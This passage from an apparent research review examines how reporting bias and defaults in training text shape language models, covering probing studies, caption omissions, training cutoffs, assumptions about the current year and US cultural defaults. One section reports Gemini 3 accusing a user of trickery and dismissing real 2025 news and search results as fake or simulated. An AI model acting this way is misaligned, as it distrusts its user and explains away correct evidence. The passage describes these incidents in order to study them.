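In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the internal directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probabilities did, and sometimes much better. This was also true of the pairs built to mislead. In smaller models, the probabilities worked better for some distinctions.

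Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. Here are some of the estimates for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| "Someone is about to …" | People who said it was possible | Estimate from hidden states | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
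| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence probabilities hardly distinguish a car from a cloud. The hidden states do, and they also reflect people's uncertainty about the five days. The hidden-state method had an advantage because it used three measurements of each sentence, while the probability method used only one. However, three arbitrary directions in the same hidden states predicted people's answers less well than those three measurements did.

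Much of the failure Michaelov and colleagues found therefore comes from treating a model's probabilities as its judgment of what is possible. The failure still matters when a model writes, because its text depends on those probabilities. A model may also not use the information in its hidden state, and Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that changing that state along these directions changes what the model writes.

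### Assumptions that depend on the context

A model can rely on memory to some extent in all of these tests, because a sentence such as "The laptop bought the teacher" is odd wherever it appears. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed items in which the same sentence fits one context but not another. For example, "The piano is right of Ali" fits the context "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left", while "The piano is left of Ali" fits if Ali turns right instead.

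With contexts C₁ and C₂ and targets T₁ and T₂, a model gets full marks if

`p(T₁ | C₁) > p(T₁ | C₂)` and `p(T₂ | C₂) > p(T₂ | C₁)`

The model gets half a mark if only one of these conditions holds, so guessing scores 50%. Each comparison involves a single target, so how common that target's words are doesn't affect the result. The dataset has 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social relations to the properties of materials.

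Of 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the best scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone who is rude to another person is insulting them, with an average of 86%. They did worst on spatial relations, such as which side of someone a piano is on, with an average of 62%. The best score there was 75%, compared with 96% for people. People talk about rudeness far more than about which side of them an object is on, so reporting bias may explain part of this difference, but the study didn't test that.

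Details that shouldn't matter also affected the models. Replacing the names, objects and places in the items changed two models' scores by as much as seven points, and people's scores by two. Many people wrongly accepted that if a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is then to the south.

Ivanova and colleagues also asked the models directly, with two solved examples in the prompt, and nearly all did worse than when the researchers compared probabilities. Some models gave every statement the same rating. The researchers counted these ties as half right, which hid how uninformative the ratings were. When they counted ties as wrong, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell to 59% and a small model called MPT-7B fell to 2%. MPT-7B had done about as well as Llama 3 when they compared probabilities, so testing it only with direct questions would have missed nearly everything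 it had learned.

These scores date from 2024 and come from open models that are now far behind the best, so they don't show what current models lack. Later work suggests that the models had some spatial knowledge despite their weakness in spatial relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model's hidden states represent basic spatial relations in a geometrically consistent way. But that study did not cover movement, such as the turn that changes which side of Ali the piano is on.

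Researchers usually have to question the leading commercial models directly, because most developers don't give access to the full set of probabilities. This is less of a handicap than it was for MPT-7B, because better models follow instructions well, but direct questioning has its own bias. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards the more popular option in multiple-choice questions. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 64-fold increase in size improved accuracy without reducing this lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models in 2025, also showed it. The lean was weaker, but still clear, in models trained to reason before they answer.

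Such a bias would raise a model's score on most tests of background assumptions, because the popular answer is usually correct. A model that picks "yellow" for a banana because it is the popular answer gets the same score as one that has learned what bananas look like. Testers can distinguish the two only with questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as the colour of an unripe banana.

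## Sensory, spatial and negative facts that text rarely carries

A model trained only on text can learn that bananas are yellow if writers say so, or if the colour follows from something else they say. People blind from birth also have to learn what many things look like largely from language, so their knowledge gives some idea of how much language can supply. Photographs seem an obvious source for what writers leave out.

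### What people blind from birth know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. In one task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

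If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words. Their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. For example, someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers.

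The mistakes fit this account. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, like most land mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe. Blind participants were also more likely to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so most sighted people said "skin". Colour is much harder to infer this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

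Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to reject language as a source. They used simple programs that represent each word as a list of numbers, learned by predicting which words surround it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so they could check whether "shark" is closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The similarities between animals partly matched both groups' piles and also reflected which animals are related. The word representations contained much less information about colour than about shape.

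Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed in their response, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, that language is probably a key source, but disputed how people learn from it. On every feature, blind and sighted people resembled each other more than they resembled the program, which also made mistakes that people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. These programs were far simpler than a modern language model, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what text can teach. Their successes are more informative because the programs had no separate mechanism for reasoning about kinds.

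Blind people can't easily infer an animal's colour from its kind, but this doesn't explain why they hadn't learned it from descriptions, since sighted people name colours easily. Kim and colleagues had considered whether people talk about animals' colours less than one would think, but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, found some evidence in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one, as with "white elephant". Only 25% of colour descriptions gave the typical colour. A blind person who remembered them all would still get most of the animals wrong, so blind people's poor results on colour are compatible with learning from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues also point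 out that people probably learn from language that an ostrich is a bird, which makes it hard to separate what people infer from what they learn from descriptions.

An older explanation, from John Locke, is that a blind person can connect the word "round" to shapes she has felt, but can connect "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but it can't be the full explanation, because people blind from birth learn a good deal about colour. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report in *Learning about color from language* that many of these people associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with "hot".

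On this evidence, the hardest facts to learn from text are those that writers seldom state and that don't follow from anything else they write.

### Ratings of senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such gaps across about 4,400 English words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on seven general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for actions of the torso.

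The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because the models kept answering that they had no body.

For most of the general features, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with the average human rating, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 on pleasantness. Agreement was weaker for the senses and for movement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

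| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General (pleasantness, size and so on) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

This standard is lenient. Individual raters are erratic, so a model that gives roughly the average rating can agree with a person better than another person does. Even so, the three models other than GPT-4 did not meet it for any sense or body part.

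Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be hardest for language models because people rarely describe it, or because understanding it depends more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The first fits Gordon and Van Durme's point that hardly anyone writes that walking involves moving one's legs.

To estimate what images add, the researchers compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM. In the human ratings, vision had a correlation of 0.69 with how easily people can imagine a thing and 0.01 with taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the features that correlated most strongly with vision, and the strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%.

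It is less certain that images caused the improvement. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images without knowing more about the training. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap on taste, from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05, though photographs don't show how things taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

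Some of the remaining gap may come from the rating task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on a subset of the human ratings substantially improved models' agreement with people. The fine-tuning may have taught the models something about the senses, or only how people use the rating scale.

### What images add about objects

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues compared more similar models in an earlier study, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022). They built a test called ViComTe that covers the colour, shape, material and relative size of objects, and which objects appear together. Most of the answers come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and their properties.

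The image labels in Visual Genome match people's judgments of colour much more closely than ordinary text does. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in Visual Genome matched the crowdworkers' choice 80.2% of the time, compared with 35.5% for Wikipedia. The most frequent colour for penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because Wikipedia has an article on a species called the blue penguin.

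Zhang and colleagues compared BERT with Oscar, a model with the same design that was also trained on captioned images. They tested both with text-only prompts, optimised automatically for each model. Oscar gave the right colour 67.9% of the time and BERT 47.4%. For material, the scores were 66.2% and 45.2%. The difference was smaller for shape (81.3% and 76.1%) and almost zero for size. Larger versions of the two models did not do consistently better.

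The phrasing of the question again made a great difference. With the researchers' own prompts, BERT had named the right shape only 6.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues blame the scarcity of shape words in text, but BERT can't have lacked all the knowledge that the better prompts brought out. (The optimised prompts may also have taught it which shapes are common.)

To find out whether the benefit came from the images or the captions, the researchers trained another BERT from scratch on the captions alone. It matched people's colour judgments better than ordinary BERT did, though not as well as Oscar. So part of the benefit came from training on text whose writers were describing what they saw.

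### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues argue that captions rarely mention position, time, number or absence, and they attribute this to Grice's maxims, including the maxim of quantity. A photograph of a cat beside a dog shows which animal is on the left, but a model that learns from captioned photographs can learn what "left of" looks like only if some captions use those words.

Someone who captions a photograph "a cat left of a dog" gives the arrangement an importance it probably doesn't have, and has to choose whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. "A cat and a dog" avoids both problems. People who do mention position tend to locate the smaller, more movable thing by the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster". Nobody captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will fall, because that is obvious,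 and other predictions would be guesses. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats" and rarely tells readers anything they want to know. Someone captioning a photograph of a cat and a dog has no reason to mention that there are no parrots.

To measure these omissions, Kamath and colleagues searched the captions used to train several open models for keywords such as "left of" and "under" for position, "before" and "after" for time, the numbers from two to ten, and "not". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 matches of each type by hand and corrected the totals. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, they estimate that 0.1% of captions use these words to describe position, 0.1% contain a relevant negation, 0.2% describe time and 1.7% give a count (8.8% before the correction). By comparison, 3.2% of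 captions contain the word "black".

These are rough estimates, and the keywords leave out other ways of describing position, such as "behind". The training method helps explain why even about two million captions, 0.1% of two billion, may not be enough to learn from. CLIP, a widely used type of image-and-text model, learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. If a caption mentions a cat left of a dog, "cat" and "dog" will usually be enough to find the right image, so the model can ignore "left of" without making more errors.

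### How models did on the four tests

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks that use photographs. For position, a model decides whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. For counting, it picks a number from two to ten. For time, it chooses between a caption that places the scene before an event and one that places it after. For negation, it chooses among four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which is true.

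| Accuracy (%) | Position | Counting | Time | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, one of the larger versions | 26.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 74.5 | 28.4 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 98.3 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 83.5 | 42.0 |
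| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 97.0 | 64.7 |
| People (pairs of experts) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". It would match a photograph of a brown dog to "a dog that is not brown", so the better it recognised attributes, the lower it scored on negation. It did best on counting, the most common of the four skills in its training captions, but the counting benchmark's images came from LAION, so OpenCLIP may have seen many of them in training.

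The researchers then tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion captioned images. More computing power did not improve results on position or time. It helped very slightly on negation, where the error rate stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall. It lowered scores on three of the tests and raised the negation score by four points, so speakers of other languages probably leave out much the same things.

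This is good evidence that collecting more web captions won't teach a CLIP-like model what "left of" looks like. It is much weaker evidence about large models in general, since several models in the table nearly solved the position test. The developers of the commercial models haven't disclosed enough about their training to tell whether size or better data made the difference. Data or training methods seem to matter a great deal, since Qwen2-VL did better than GPT-4o on position and negation with only 7 billion parameters. But size may matter too, because LLaVA-1.5, also with 7 billion parameters, scored only 37.6% on position.

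The newest models in the study date from 2024, and those of late 2026 are far stronger, so the weak scores on negation don't show a limit of current models. Even at the time, the cause may not have been a lack of knowledge, since o1, which was trained to reason before answering, scored almost three times as high as GPT-4o.

### Why colour is easier than "before"

Larger text-only models are much better than smaller ones at naming typical colours, which seems to contradict the claim that scale cannot overcome reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues attribute the difference to how words combine with other words. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so a model can learn what "black" looks like from any black object and recognise it in others. It can learn "yellow" from taxis and lemons and then recognise that a banana is yellow, even if nobody ever captions one "a yellow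 banana". The moments before a game and before an exam, by contrast, have almost nothing visible in common, so examples of one do little to help a model learn the other. The model therefore needs many more examples of "before", which is also much rarer in captions than "black".

That explains how models learn colours from images, but the text-only models had no images. For them, it matters that the usual colour of a banana is a lasting fact about bananas, so a model can collect evidence for it from many texts and store the answer. A cat's position relative to a dog is specific to one photograph, so a model can't learn it by reading and has to work it out from the image each time.

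Words such as "before" and "not" appear constantly in training text, so text-only models can learn how they are used. But captions don't connect these words to what a scene looks like.

### Asking people to write what they would omit

If people leave these things out because nobody asks for them, asking should make people include them more often. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to request all four types of information. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each type.

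| Instructions | Position | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (no request for any of the four) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| The researchers' own (asks for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can evidently state these facts when they have a reason to. But asking for one type of information did little to elicit the others, so whoever writes the instructions has to know in advance what is missing. Asking for longer captions isn't enough. When the researchers required at least 50 words instead of eight, the share of captions with positions and counts about doubled, but none of the 50 captions mentioned time or used a negation.

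Captions written by a model can also be wrong. GPT-4 followed instructions to include counts and positions when it wrote captions for LLaVA-1.5's training data, but many of them were incorrect. For example, it wrote "left of" where the image showed "right of".

Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a large model on captions of the new kind, so they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of examples but only 6.9% involving counting, it reached 50.7%. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions, not from the new captions, so the experiment tests only the effect of the proportion. The gain was small, and the model remained far behind Molmo, whose training data contained nearly three times as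 large a share of counting as LLaVA-1.5's.

Better instructions also can't add what the photographs don't show. Most counts in the new captions were of two things, partly because few photographs contained more than two of anything.

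## Assumptions that fit the writers but not the model or its user

A model can also learn an assumption correctly and still make mistakes by relying on it. Someone who wrote about "the new president" in 2017 did not need to give the year, and someone in Ohio who tells the neighbours to call 911 does not need to add that this is the American number. These assumptions hold for the writers and their readers, but a model that applies them to a user in Madrid in 2026 will get the president and the phone number wrong.

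Some of these mistakes are reasonable guesses. If a user asks for the emergency number and gives no hint of where she is, the model has to ask, list several numbers or pick the most likely one, which will sometimes be wrong. A wrong default is an assumption the model keeps despite better evidence in the prompt or in what it learned. Users can prevent a bad guess by supplying the missing fact, but this may not correct a wrong default.

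### How old text pulls a model back

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether models' knowledge reaches that date. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, collected a version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023, and checked which month's versions a model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff. Models trained on a dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 had an effective cutoff of March 2020. But RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

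Cheng and colleagues found two causes: new crawls of the web contain a lot of old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. The training data can therefore include many old versions of a popular article but only one new version. Another model, FalconRW, trained on no pages from Wikipedia's own site, yet it was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other websites had copied them.

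Older text also affects which answer a model gives to a question whose answer has changed. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a target year's answers to 5,000 questions, chosen because it could already sometimes answer them correctly for that year. This raised its score on new questions by up to 62%, judged by the 2022 answers, even though the prompts never mentioned a date. Llama 2 must have already learned many of the newer answers but wrongly defaulted to older ones. Stating the year in the prompt and adding a few examples also helped, but less.

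Newer models still give outdated answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the current answer to 71% of the test's questions, an outdated answer to 15% and one of its other wrong answers to only 3%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 55%, 25% and 14%.

### Two versions of the current year

A model can reveal what year it takes to be the present without being asked. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and recorded the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") and of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). They took the current year to be the first year y for which

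`p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)`

In 13 models without post-training, the year treated as the present differed from the training cutoff by an average of only ten months. The models' choice of tense seems to come directly from the training text. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on a general web corpus and then on a smaller, more selective one. Based on counts of the verbs that follow "In [year] there", the present was 2020 in the first corpus and 2024 in the second. After training on the second corpus, the present year implied by the two tested versions of the model moved from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

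When asked directly for the year before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most frequent year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the conversations before fine-tuning, the model answered 2223.

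Developers often put the date in a model's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. This works for getting the model to state the right year, but much less well for getting the tense right. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models every year from 1900 to 2250 in turn as the current year.

| Model | Stated the year it was told | Changed tense at that year |
|---|---|---|
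| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned with a year in the prompt | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53% |

When the prompt gave the year as 2041, the OLMo model also gave the year as 2041, but it still switched to the present and future tense at 2024. Editing the model's parameters could correct either the year it stated or the year its tenses implied, but correcting one left the other nearly unchanged.

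Completing half a sentence is an artificial test, and a model may treat "In 2035 there" as the start of a quotation from another document. Most of the target years were also absurd. Still, the results suggest that a model that gives the correct date when asked may write things that don't fit that date.

### What a model should guess

A model that has no date in its prompt shouldn't assume that the current date is its training cutoff. Developers release a model months after its cutoff, and people then use it for a year or more. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, which came out that May. If people use it evenly for 18 months after its release, the average conversation takes place 13 months after the cutoff, so the best single guess for the date would be about February 2026.

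Models also tend to place their own cutoff too early, which makes the error larger. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff date the developer gives with the date the model gives and with an estimate from testing the model's knowledge of events.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives | Latest estimate from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
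| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | Not published | September 2023 | July 2024 |

One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years afterward, so a model's training data always contains relatively little about the last few months it covers. Another is that any chatbots described in the training text are earlier ones, with earlier cutoffs.

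### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). The day before, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried to convince the model that it was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and pictures, and it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed out supposed giveaways. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He then noticed that its search tool was off. After he turned the tool on and the model ran a single search, it replied that its "internal clock was wrong".

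Gemini 2.5 had made a similar mistake that spring. In the user report *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, it apologised and wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

Search didn't always settle the matter either. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 produced in February 2026 before answering ordinary questions about the news. In one case, the reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing the model. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted computation.

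These are individual reports, so they don't establish how often the models did this. But they are clear cases of a wrong default, since the models had the right date in their context and explained it away. The training data plausibly accounts for this. Before the cutoff, a text that described events of 2026 as already past could only be fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model that has learned this correctly will treat a genuine article from 2026 as suspect, just as a reader in 2024 would have.

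Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts the model's training data, the model may rely on the training data instead. The guide recommends stating that the supplied text is the only source of information for the session. A commenter on the blog post proposes a longer-lasting remedy, which is to teach models during training that their knowledge will be months out of date and that the news will therefore contain things they would not have predicted.

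### Whose country is the default

People writing for their compatriots leave out the country as well as the year. Much of models' training text comes from rich English-speaking countries, so these countries' customs most often appear without the country being named. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that models' performance on psychological tasks was most like that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance declined steeply with distance from those populations (a correlation of −0.70).

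A model could resemble Americans without assuming that its users are American. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested that assumption with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They asked 32 models each question in 12 languages and never named a country. Some overlap with American answers is innocent, because the legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. They therefore subtracted the share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one:

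`US bias = P(response includes the US answer) − P(a local answer equals the US answer)`

Across the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. The next table breaks down the responses beyond those expected by coincidence.

| What the response did | Share of responses |
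|---|---|
| Gave the right local answer and added the American one | 17.5% |
| Chose the answer that fits the US when several countries share the language | 8.7% |
| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% |
| Mentioned the US only as a comparison | 1.4% |

The cases in the largest group are hard to count as errors. When asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, one model's answer was that it depends on the location, followed by the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. That is sensible when the user's location is unknown, although nothing in the question called for the American code. It is much worse when a model replaces the local answer with an American one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the American constitution, which is a poor guess at what almost anyone asking in French means.

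Post-training made the American bias stronger in every family of models that the researchers compared. It also made models list more answers, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). When a model offers alternatives, the American answer is usually among them. Naming the country ("Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?") removed the ambiguity, but models still made some errors. Among models that got over 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones gave American answers in a larger share of their mistakes.

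### What naming the country corrects

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 everyday scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. They asked three open models what to do in these scenarios and had two other models judge whether the advice fitted the custom. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. According to the profile for Indonesia, people there don't open gifts straight away, so good advice is to set the present aside.

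| Advice that fitted the custom | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country named | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country named and custom stated | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country named and opposite custom stated | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Nothing indicated that an unlabelled party was in Indonesia, so the low scores in the top row are partly bad luck. But when no country was named, the advice fitted five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than it fitted the others, which is evidence of a default. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also found that, of the countries tested, naming the United States changed the models' hidden states least, as we would expect if it was already their default.

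Correcting defaults through the prompt is risky because these models followed a false statement about a custom nearly as readily as a true one (bottom row). They still had the right answer, because when the researchers blocked Llama's access to the false statement, the share of fitting advice rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt gave only the country. Gemini 3 had the opposite problem with dates and rejected a true statement. Fine-tuning on examples with false customs raised the share of fitting advice in the bottom row to between 85% and 93%, including for countries not in the examples, but slightly lowered it when the stated custom was true.

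Stronger models have a similar default. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same ratings, first for each named society and then with no society named. With no society named, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

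The unlabelled ratings were not especially close to Americans' real answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how well their real answers matched these ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default is therefore the model's picture of America, which may reflect what Americans write about more than how they behave.

Even with the society named, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey answers did. The models were also poor at telling which societies would object more to a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour, which would make this another case of reporting bias. Asking in the local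 language helped modestly, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular culture can even move its answers further from that culture's values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' answers to a values survey and the values of six countries. With no instruction, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which is from a Chinese company, were closest to the United States. Telling the models to answer as someone from Japan moved DeepSeek much closer to Japan (from a distance of 252 to 98) but hardly moved GPT-5 (from 255 to 253). The French version of the instruction moved DeepSeek away from France, from 153 to 209. With the Iranian version, GPT-5 ended up far closer to China than to Iran.

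Part of the difficulty is that models don't always use the knowledge they have. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did better when a question in English named the culture than when a question in the local language did not. Putting a random word from the culture before the local-language question closed much of this gap, so even a slight hint can change which country a model assumes. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no culture was named, which is a reasonable response to missing information. But naming the culture also made the answers more stereotyped.

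### The unmarked person

Writers mostly put a colour word before "tomato" when the colour is unusual. They describe people the same way, and are more likely to write "female surgeon" than "male surgeon" if they expect surgeons to be men. Male then becomes the unmarked case, and readers picture a man when the text doesn't give the surgeon's gender.

Suppose that 30 of 100 surgeons are women, and that writers mention the sex of one woman in five but only one man in a hundred. The training text will then contain six surgeons labeled female for every 0.7 labeled male, so a program that counted only the labels would conclude that about 90% of surgeons are women. Among the surgeons without a label, 74% are men, slightly more than the true 70%.

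The larger distortion comes from treating that 74% as if it were 100%. A model that always writes the likeliest pronoun will make every surgeon a man when the gender isn't stated. Each guess is reasonable by itself, but the errors all leave out women, so a thousand such stories would include no women surgeons.

Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this kind of default for where people live. Among countries that share a language, models favoured the larger ones. In Spanish, answers for Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States appeared more often than an even split would predict, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, models favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. If a model knows only that someone writes in Spanish, Mexico is a better guess than Bolivia, but it is wrong for every Bolivian. The models still spread their answers more evenly than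 population would suggest. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 is an even share. Post-training generally helped here, because a model that lists several countries leaves fewer out.

Telling a model what kind of person it is answering about doesn't guarantee a better answer. Most people in the survey of everyday norms were students, so Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students. Its estimates changed considerably, but their average correlation with the students' real ratings across societies was only slightly higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.28 when students weren't mentioned.

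### The assistant among the writers

Nearly everyone who wrote the training text had a body, a family and a working day. When an assistant says "our ancestors", the example Marks and colleagues give, it carries over an assumption that was true of those writers. Post-training corrects this at least when the question is direct. The models that Xu and colleagues questioned about the senses kept replying that they had no body. The same model can make the slip and still answer the direct question correctly, much as a model can state the year it was told but use tenses that fit a different year. A phrase such as "our ancestors" is therefore weak evidence that a model would call itself human if someone asked.

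## Why models that know a background fact fail to apply it

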